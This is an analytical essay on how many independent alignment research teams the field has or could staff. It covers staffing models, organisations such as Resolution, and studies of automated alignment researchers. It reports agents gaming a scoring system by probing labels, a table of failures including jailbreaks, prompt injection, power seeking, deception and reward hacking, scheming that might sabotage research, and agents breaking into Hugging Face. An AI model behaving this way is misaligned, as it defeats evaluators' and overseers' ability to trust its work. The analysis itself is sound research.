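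Kitcher's chemists might never divide in this way on their own, because each would sensibly choose the method most likely to work. Competition for a prize could help, since anyone using an unpopular method would have fewer rivals for the credit. But if that method needs a critical mass, no one gains by switching to it alone, so the head of a laboratory may have to move a whole group at once. Competing firms may also duplicate too much research, even when uncertainty justifies some duplication, according to a model in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*.

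Kitcher assumes that the chemists know each method's chances, that any chemist can do either job, and that everyone can recognise a correct answer. None of these is true of alignment. His model may also be fragile. On a research page called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two of its key assumptions and got qualitatively different behaviour. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* that Weisberg and Muldoon's own model of how scientists should spread out does not show any benefit from dividing the work. Models like these can show what the best number of teams depends on, but not what that number is.

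Teams can also lose their independence by persuading each other too soon. In Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, simulated researchers choose between a familiar action that works half the time and a new one that, unknown to them, is slightly better. In each round they try the action they prefer, see their neighbours' results and update their beliefs. When everybody sees everybody's results, the group agrees faster but is more likely to settle on the worse action, because one run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the better one.

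Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with other settings and found that this happens only when learning is very difficult. With six researchers making 1,000 trials a round, sharing less improved their chance of agreeing on the better action by about 2 percentage points when that action worked 51% of the time, and not at all when it worked 53% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore advise against reducing communication, though they think groups benefit from maintaining several opinions for a while. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* makes the same argument for cooperative teams in general.

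Alignment has few researchers and weak evidence, so it may be one of the difficult cases. But it is hard for any field to know this about itself, and hiding results would also hide mistakes. It is safer for teams to share their results but keep pursuing different plans long enough to test them. Teams can also be too stubborn, though. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) found that researchers with both extreme initial beliefs and limited information never reached agreement.

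### Telling success from failure

A successful attempt is useful only if people can tell that it succeeded. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of success, teams that succeed always announce it, and teams that fail wrongly claim success 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 teams, 100 would succeed and 180 of the other 900 would make false claims, so 100 of the 280 claims, or about 36%, would be true.

Adding teams produces more false claims, though it doesn't make any single claim less trustworthy. With five independent teams, there is a 41% chance of at least one success and a 63% chance of at least one false claim. With ten, these chances rise to 65% and 86%. If developers act on the first claim they hear, an extra team could do more harm than good.

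Outside reviewers can help a great deal. If a reviewer accepted every true claim and only one in five false ones, 74% of the accepted claims would be true. If a second, equally good reviewer also had to accept each claim, and the two made mistakes independently, the figure would rise to 93%. A second reviewer with the same blind spots as the first would leave it at 74%. Reviewers therefore need to be as independent as the teams, and the programmers' shared mistakes suggest that this will be hard.

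Alignment work is unusually hard to review. Kitcher's chemists could check a proposed structure, but an AI system that hides its faults may pass every test its reviewers can devise. Good reviewers also come from the same small group of people as research leads. The field should therefore not start more attempts than it can review properly, even if it has enough people to staff them.

### Letting each team act alone

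False claims are most dangerous when the people who make them can act without anyone else's agreement, for example by releasing a system they believe to be aligned. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this danger grows with the number of people who can act, even if they all have good intentions.

In their model, each of *N* agents estimates an action's value to the world. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One agent would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With five agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. The chance rises even though the agents are unbiased on average, because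 the action happens if even the most optimistic agent favors it.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

One remedy is for each agent to demand stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, and their true values vary as much as the agents' errors in estimating them, four agents should each act only when their estimate is above 1. For the harmful action with a value of −1, this cuts the chance that at least one agent acts from about 50% to 9%. For a beneficial action with a value of 1, the chance falls only from almost 100% to 94%.

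A majority vote works better still in this example. Five agents who voted would approve the harmful action about 3% of the time, compared with 58% if each acted alone. If everyone had to agree, the five would reject the beneficial action 58% of the time, because one overcautious agent could block it.

The strongest objection to Bostrom and colleagues' principle comes from history. They admit that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that it is not clear the principle would have done more good than harm. For example, most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would probably have voted against his leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, treats this admission as a reason to favour unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better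 than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so heavily that more of it was useful. This debate is hard to settle, but history is a poor guide to releasing a superintelligent system, since people might not be able to undo a mistake.

The model applies to organisations that can build and release such systems, or publish something dangerous, but not to a research team that can only recommend a method to others. Ten alignment teams therefore need not create ten separate chances of a disastrous release, provided that all their claims must pass a common review before anyone acts on them. This review matters most when the teams are different. Five teams with identical blind spots would be wrong in the same 16% of cases as one team, while independent teams would be wrong in different cases, so their variety, though useful for research, makes it more dangerous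 to let each team decide alone.

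## Working out how many independent teams could be staffed now

The people now working directly on alignment could staff about seven independent teams of 20 if one in twenty of them can lead a team, but only three if one in fifty can. Nobody has measured the share who can lead, so any estimate of the number of teams depends mostly on a guess about that share.

### The staffing formula

Suppose *N* people work in the field and a fraction *s* of them can lead research. Each team needs *S* people, of whom *L* must be leads. The field then has enough leads for *sN* / *L* teams and enough people for *N* / *S* teams. It can staff the smaller of these two numbers of teams, rounded down. Any spare leads work as ordinary team members.

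The table applies the formula to three populations: McAleese's 600 technical safety researchers, 300 people to represent the "few hundred" who do direct alignment work if incremental research counts, and 50 to represent the few dozen who work directly on superintelligent alignment. A team of 20 is about the size of OpenAI's former Superalignment team, and 60 is near the middle of the range for a large empirical group. The number of leads per team is an assumption.

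| People | Share who can lead | Leads | Teams of 20, with 2 leads each | Teams of 60, with 4 leads each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 600 | 5% | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| 600 | 10% | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 300 | 2% | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 300 | 5% | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| 300 | 10% | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 50 | 2% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 5% | 2 or 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 10% | 5 | 2 | 0 |

When 5% of people or fewer can lead, the field runs out of leads before other staff. The exception is a field of 50 people, which is too small to fill a team of 60 however many can lead. At 10%, teams of 20 use up leads and people at the same time, so a higher share of leads would not add more teams of that size.

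The zeros understate how many teams could work on superintelligent alignment. Some of that work suits small theory groups, and 50 people could form ten groups of five if ten of them could lead. One in five is a high share of leaders, but many of these people already work on their own ideas, alone or in tiny groups.

In the baseline case, 300 people, 5% of whom can lead, could staff seven teams of 20. The next table changes one input at a time to show which matters most.

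| Input | Range tried | Number of teams |
|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 50 to 600 | 1 to 15 |
| Share who can lead | 2% to 10% | 3 to 15 |
| Leads needed in each team of 20 | 3 down to 1 | 5 to 15 |
| Size of each team | 60 (4 leads) down to 20 (2 leads) | 3 to 7 |

The number of people affects the number of teams most, but only because the range includes the 50 who already work on superintelligent alignment. A broader count is more suitable for estimating who could staff a new attempt, and going from 300 to 600 people only doubles the number of teams. The share of people who can lead then matters most. Finding 15 more leads would raise the number of teams from seven to 15, whereas hiring 300 more contributors who cannot lead would leave it at seven.

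McAleese's list provides a rough check on that share. It has 66 active organisations after removing a duplicate row. If each has one person who sets its agenda, which Teichman found was the usual pattern, leads are about 11% of the people on the list. This is probably too high, since some founders are continuing other people's research and some of the organisations do evaluations or security. However, large companies have several people who could lead, which would raise the share. The 5% used above is equivalent to assuming that about half of the organisations have someone who could lead an attempt at the whole problem.

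The formula also assumes that everyone is free to change jobs. If half of the 300 stayed in their current jobs, the number of teams would fall from seven to three.

### The teams that exist

The median organisation on McAleese's list has five FTEs, so the field is not organised into anything like seven teams of 20. Of the 66 organisations, 43 have fewer than ten FTEs and 15 have between ten and 19. Only eight have 20 or more, and none has as many as 60. Four of those eight mainly train people, run hackathons or evaluate models. The others are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire and the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

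The 43 smallest organisations have about 165 FTEs between them, enough for eight teams of 20. But most of their founders would have to drop their own plans to join a merged team, and the field would lose some of the variety that makes separate attempts worthwhile.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025), the third edition of an annual survey that tries to cover every line of technical work, estimates staff numbers by research agenda. The largest estimate is for iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting it towards better outputs. More than 500 FTEs work on this "in some sense", mostly in the teams at AI companies that refine models after their initial training. The review estimates that 10 to 50 FTEs work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

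Most of the 500 cannot be on McAleese's list, since he counted only 85 people at the three largest labs. Many are presumably making products more useful as well as better behaved. If they count as alignment researchers, the field is roughly twice McAleese's total, but nearly all of the extra people work on one approach.

That approach rests on many assumptions. According to Arb Research, they include that AI progress is smooth, that training does not give a model hidden goals of its own, and that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice. If one of these is false in a way that matters, hundreds of people could be wrong for the same reason.

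The survey divides the rest of the field finely, with more than 70 headings in all. Most of these address one part of the alignment problem, and few are plans for solving all of it. Some parts have many more agendas than others. The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

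These figures are rough. Arb Research's staff spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, someone from AE Studio reported that three papers listed under the company's work had made-up titles, and that a listed critique of that work did not exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had invented them. The survey is useful for learning what people work on, but its staff estimates are too inaccurate to use in the formula.

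### Resolution

The clearest recent attempt to build a new team is Resolution, a non-profit co-founded by Irving. It launched in June 2026 as Sequent and announced its new name two weeks later.

Resolution argues that most work at AI companies finds and fixes faults without explaining when the fixes will stop working. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, it wants reasons to believe that good behaviour in tests will continue in situations nobody can test. One route is a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn. Another is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method will bring the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level given enough data and training time. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It does not expect to prove it for real neural networks.

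It calls its plan a portfolio of bets, all of which could fail. The areas it has named include:

- scalable oversight, which covers methods such as debate for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors
- learning theory
- heuristic arguments, which try to explain how a model produces its behaviour well enough to predict rare failures
- game theory
- the study of the personas that models adopt

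A handful of research directors will each choose their own direction and hire their own staff, and all will report to Irving.

At its launch, Resolution wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million and to have 40 to 80 FTEs within two years. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant only six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution.

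Hiring will probably be harder. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advertisement for another new team, lists salaries from $236,000 to $930,000. Sixty people at the second-lowest level, $346,000 each, would cost about $21 million a year. The base grant would therefore cover their salaries for five years, but not computing or other costs. Smaller non-profits will struggle to match that pay.

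Resolution has named 12 people in its announcements, seven on the founding team and five on a later one, and has mentioned others who have joined. It therefore had more than 12 staff in autumn 2026, but probably still well below the 40 to 80 it wants by mid-2028.

Most of the people it started with were already working on alignment, so its launch would barely have changed a headcount of the field. Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and two other founders came from the institute's alignment team, which had run a £30 million research programme. The remaining four came from Timaeus, a small group that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment. McAleese put Timaeus at eight FTEs in 2025.

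But neither group was clearly making a complete attempt on its own. Resolution thinks that singular learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training but not what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight could help decide what to aim for, but it needs a better account of what models are likely to learn. Combining the two and adding engineers and computing power may have produced one complete attempt.

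The later team is closer to an addition. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen introduces five researchers who will try to build a new theory of how minds work, continuing the tradition of MIRI's former team. This restores a line of research that had lost its main team. Gillen does not expect the work to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and thinks delaying or stopping the race towards it is generally a higher priority than technical research. He also says joining does not mean endorsing everything else Resolution does.

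Resolution has probably added one or two attempts and very few leads. It admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting people who could have founded other organisations. At its launch it had no plans to hire people who still needed substantial mentoring, though Gillen plans to take on interns and junior researchers for the agent foundations team later. Resolution's best answer to concerns about the shortage is that it will publish openly, give some of its grant to other researchers and urge funders to support smaller groups.

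Resolution's two reasons for putting everything in one organisation are also in tension. The portfolio is meant to protect against the failure of any one bet. But Resolution also expects a partial success in one area to fill gaps in another, and groups that share ideas only every six months would have very few chances to do this in a few years. The more the projects depend on one another, the more they become a single attempt. The agent foundations team looks separate enough to count on its own, but the work on oversight and learning theory should count as one team.

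### New companies that publish little

Investors have put far more money into new AI companies than philanthropists have put into Resolution. The Economist counted 29 research companies that started over two years and raised $23 billion between them, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). Only slightly more than half had published any code, often as research demonstrations, and fewer than 35% had a commercial product.

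The most relevant of these is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded in June 2024. The company claims on its website to have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It intends to advance AI capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. It has reportedly raised $8 billion, fifty times Resolution's grant.

Safe Superintelligence easily has enough money for a credible attempt, and because it trains its own models, it doesn't need anyone's permission to study them. But it hasn't published an account of how it could succeed. It may have a good plan and a reasonable motive for keeping it secret, since some alignment ideas would also help competitors build more capable systems. Still, outsiders can't tell whether its approach differs from the labs' or how many of its staff work on alignment rather than capabilities, and they couldn't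 review a claim of success. It is therefore fairest to list Safe Superintelligence as a possible attempt and leave it out of the total.

Most of the other new companies have weaker claims. Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion, offers a service for customising models and aims to build AI that extends human will and judgement. That aim is a product goal rather than a plan for aligning superintelligence. Conjecture, an older startup, has investigated a design that limits an AI system's abilities and makes it reason in ways people can follow. Other researchers can at least criticise that idea, though it is unclear whether Conjecture has the staff to test it.

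### Which groups are making a credible attempt

The verdicts below are judgements from public information, and the staff figures for companies are especially uncertain.

| Group | How it could succeed | Staff | Credible attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Train good character, use models to supervise stronger models, and monitor them | 40 FTEs in 2025 on McAleese's list; 119 safety staff in Glass.ai's count | Yes |
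| Google DeepMind | A similar mixture, with a published plan | 30 FTEs in 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | A similar mixture | 15 FTEs in 2025 | Doubtful; Arb Research found no public alignment agenda |
| Resolution, oversight and learning theory | Find theoretical reasons why good behaviour will last | At least the seven founders | Yes, if it can hire |
| Resolution, agent foundations | Develop a new theory of minds | 5 | Yes, if there is enough time |
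| ARC | Explain models' behaviour formally and predict rare failures | 5 full-time researchers | Yes, as a small theory group |
| LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio | Build AI that predicts and explains but does not pursue goals | 10 FTEs in 2025 | Possibly; it may lack the staff and computing power |
| Redwood Research | Get useful work from models that may be misaligned | 10 FTEs in 2025 | No; it works mainly on control |
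| Safe Superintelligence | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

ARC's five researchers would be far too few for an experimental programme, but they are enough for a small theory group, and they have a distinct approach. Requiring teams of at least 20 would exclude both ARC and the agent foundations team, leaving little besides the companies and perhaps Resolution.

Five groups in the table pass, two of them conditionally, and adding OpenAI and LawZero would make seven. The match with the formula's middle estimate is a coincidence, because the formula is based on teams of 20 and several of these groups are much smaller.

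### Allowing for dependence

Several of these groups could stop at the same time, regardless of their ideas, because they share a funder. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. It is Resolution's only funder so far, so a single funding decision could end both of Resolution's teams. It also funds Kairos's training programmes and Arb Research's survey. There are whole groups of projects that Coefficient Giving cannot fund, and a promising approach among them may never get a team.

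New donors might reduce this dependence, but much of their money would come from the AI industry. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers more than AI safety and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' value. Redwood, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, was one of the outside groups OpenAI asked to investigate when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A fall in share prices could reduce funding for reviewers like Redwood just as the companies were cutting their own safety budgets.

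The same people are also involved in several organisations. Alex Holness-Tofts, a co-founder of Resolution, also co-founded LASR, another programme for new researchers, and works with MATS on founding organisations, according to a MATS profile page. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood sits on ARC's board. Such ties are normal in a small field, and they don't prove that people think alike. Irving and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked together at OpenAI and still reached opposite views. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when they discussed their disagreement in 2018 or 2019, Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more capable, while Irving expected an abrupt change somewhere beyond human ability.

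Limited access to models is a more serious common weakness. Resolution predicts that the most advanced models will stay unavailable to most people for significant periods, and that AI companies may refuse to share them with outside groups that lack strong security, or may not have the authority to share them at all. A theory group can work without these models for years, but even its best result would achieve little unless a company that builds superintelligence used it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 461* that the independence of outside groups lets them raise the alarm if a frontier lab does something dangerous. This benefit does not depend on a lab adopting their methods, but they would still need enough access to notice the danger.

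Shared assumptions reduce the count the most. Irving describes the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as versions of the same mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring. Anthropic's character training gives models general explanations of good conduct and a few firm rules, while OpenAI's relies on many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. If only one kind of character training works on superintelligent systems, this difference could let one company succeed where the other fails. But both companies have to assume that behaviour trained on tasks people can judge will carry over to tasks people cannot judge.

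Irving distrusts that assumption partly because he has seen it fail. Around 2022, he worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a model that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better, but he thinks the companies rely on this too heavily.

Resolution's oversight work could fail alongside the labs' for another reason. When Irving was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments there in which people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw in it. Irving says this problem still has no good solution and can produce wrong answers under any method of scalable oversight. If it makes scalable oversight unworkable, the three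 labs would lose a central part of their plan and Resolution one of its main bets. ARC and the agent foundations team would be much less affected, because neither relies on judging debates.

Grouped by their assumptions, the teams therefore make up three to five independent attempts. The three labs count as one because they share a plan, and ARC and the agent foundations team are the second and third. Resolution's work on oversight and learning theory would be a fourth if its theory can succeed where the labs' methods fail. LawZero would be a fifth if it can afford to test its idea. Only the labs' approach clearly has 20 or more people working on it.

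## Using AI systems to make up the shortage

If AI systems could do the work of alignment researchers, the field could run more attempts without training more people. The largest AI companies are counting on this. AI systems can already write the code for an experiment, run it and keep improving a measured result, which is much of what research contributors do. There is far less evidence that they can judge whether to trust a result, and the field is short of people who can.

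### From Superalignment to the companies' current plans

The best-known version of this idea comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one.

The team planned to study how models apply what they learn on tasks people can supervise to tasks people cannot. It also planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside a model. To check these methods, OpenAI would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its tests detected them. The promised 20% of computing power covered only what the company had secured by that date, so its share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year.

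Leike now pursues much the same goal at Anthropic. The company's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that already help to build their successors could also help to align them. A later Anthropic post, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, adds that if Claude becomes better at alignment research than the best people, the company might want Claude to align stronger models directly. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI can improve itself.

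### The argument, premise by premise

The fullest case for this plan comes from Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* His earlier essay *AI for AI safety* calls automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety. The argument has five main premises:

1. Making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, and people may have to finish it quickly because AI could greatly speed up AI development. Human researchers are too slow and too few.
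2. It is no harder to build an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts than to build an aligned superintelligence. If people could do the second unaided, they could also do the first, and then get help with the rest.
3. AI systems capable of this research will probably exist before anyone loses control of AI, because a system able to take control should also be able to do expert alignment research.
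4. Developers can get such systems to do the research well and safely.
5. Expert-level research is enough to solve the problem, and developers will give it enough time, money and computing power.

The second premise is persuasive, but it doesn't show that people can build either system, and Carlsmith accepts that they may not be able to. The fifth premise depends partly on whether companies slow down, and Carlsmith has no clever solution to a shortage of time.

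Most of his essay is about the fourth premise. It could fail if an AI system is scheming, meaning that it secretly works towards its own goals. Such a system might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. The premise could also fail without scheming if people can't tell good research from bad, because they might then reward a system for telling them what they want to hear.

How serious this is depends on the type of research. Some work has a number to improve, such as how often a model lies on a test. Other work resembles ordinary science, where people can run more experiments or check the mathematics. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about both. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate mainly by thinking about it. People have a poor record of reaching agreement in such fields. He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to develop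 better ways of checking conceptual research.

One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* replied on LessWrong that research to make AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research. Results of capabilities research eventually show up in revenue or chip production, and a company can recover from a failure and try again, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong. If the reader is right, more effort would help alignment research but could not remove its disadvantage.

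### What automated researchers have achieved

The best results so far are on problems where a score measures progress. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

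The agents could submit as many answers as they liked to the scoring system, and some of them exploited this, for example by changing a single answer and using the change in score to work out the correct label. The best method still worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another successful method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' ideas in Anthropic's real training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

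Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of problems. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can already measure:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by an adversarial prompt |
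| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
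| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix a small model. They read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and saw one another's results. Training with each method took about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the small model's general abilities.

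On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model starts at *b* and reaches *s*, where 1 is perfect, that share is (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), so going from 0.6 to 0.9 scores 75%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so a method that achieved nothing on one of them scored zero overall.

According to Anthropic's post, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced misbehaviour in almost all the tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it.

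For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

Chen and colleagues and Anthropic warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both raised the safety score and passed the check on general abilities. One round of feedback might have fixed that. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average.

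Anthropic's figures for deception are easy to misread because they compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while the ideas of six human researchers closed an average of 20%. The lead is much smaller between the best method on each side, where Anthropic says that its agents' method did 20% better.

The paper was first called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning, and their method cannot help with a failure that nobody knows how to measure.

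Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging for the idea of using weaker models to align stronger ones. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was improving the same kind of score that the researchers used to judge its work.

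Agents did much worse when the problem had no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an agent running on Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions from two unpublished papers without seeing their answers. For each question, it had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

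The agents' initial directions were close to the authors' own. They then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems when run on one of the questions.

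Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which could do better. For now, the contrast with Chen's results suggests that agents do well when someone else has decided what counts as success.

### Which scarce role AI can replace

Agents are closest to replacing people who run experiments. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the chips it trains on, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, as much as a little over six hours of one researcher's time.

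But using AI systems to do contributors' work would not always allow more teams. In the baseline case of 300 people, a lack of leads limits the field to seven teams. If AI halved the number of contributors each team needed, there would still be only seven teams, though each could do more. The same change would help more in a field of 600 people where 10% can lead and each team needs 60 people, including four leads. That field has enough people for ten teams and enough leads for 15, so halving the size of each team would allow five more.

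Agents can also do some of the work of choosing directions. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and 30 from ideas the agents chose themselves, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that agents don't need a lead to choose a method when they have good benchmarks. However, people had already chosen the ten failures and built the tests, which is a large part of a lead's job. Wen and colleagues accordingly expect the main bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

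*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared the ideas of AI agents with those in human papers. The agents often chose similar problems, for similar reasons, but were much less likely to choose the same approach. This could help a field that wants variety, since an AI system might try something people would not. But an unusual approach may also be bad. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which AI-generated ideas that reviewers had rated highly novel did not hold up when researchers carried them out.

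Judging results is the hardest part of alignment research to hand over to AI systems, because no test on current models can show whether a method will work on a superintelligent one. If an AI agent finds a training method that keeps today's models from lying in any available test, someone still has to decide whether to rely on that method for a superintelligent model.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automating alignment research could lead developers to trust a dangerous system even if none of the AI systems doing the research were scheming. The paper points out that training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to people, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones that people miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example,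 an agent might name a file "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested.

People make errors of judgement too. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they changed their minds only after later experiments and a new theory. Physicists had time to correct their mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment researchers may not have time to correct theirs.

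### Whether a thousand copies make a thousand researchers

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle do months of research in hours. That would greatly increase the amount of research done, but copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistakes.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a way to estimate how many independent votes such copies provide when they vote on an answer. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, then *N* votes are equivalent to about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. The measured correlations for repeated answers from one model ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, so a thousand copies are equivalent to between one and two independent voters.

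A thousand copies may still do more research than two people, because they can divide up a project or follow different instructions. The formula is about voting on questions with fixed answers, and some of the correlation arises because certain questions are harder. But if all thousand agree that an alignment method is safe, their agreement adds very little to the opinion of one or two.

Using models from different companies helps less than we might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were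 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this continues, the models good enough to do alignment research could be the least independent of one another.

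Two studies of other tasks also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while earlier research found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

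The last figure is the most relevant to alignment. Running many models made it very likely that at least one had the right answer, but voting could not identify which. Many automated attempts at an alignment problem could likewise include a correct solution that voting fails to identify.

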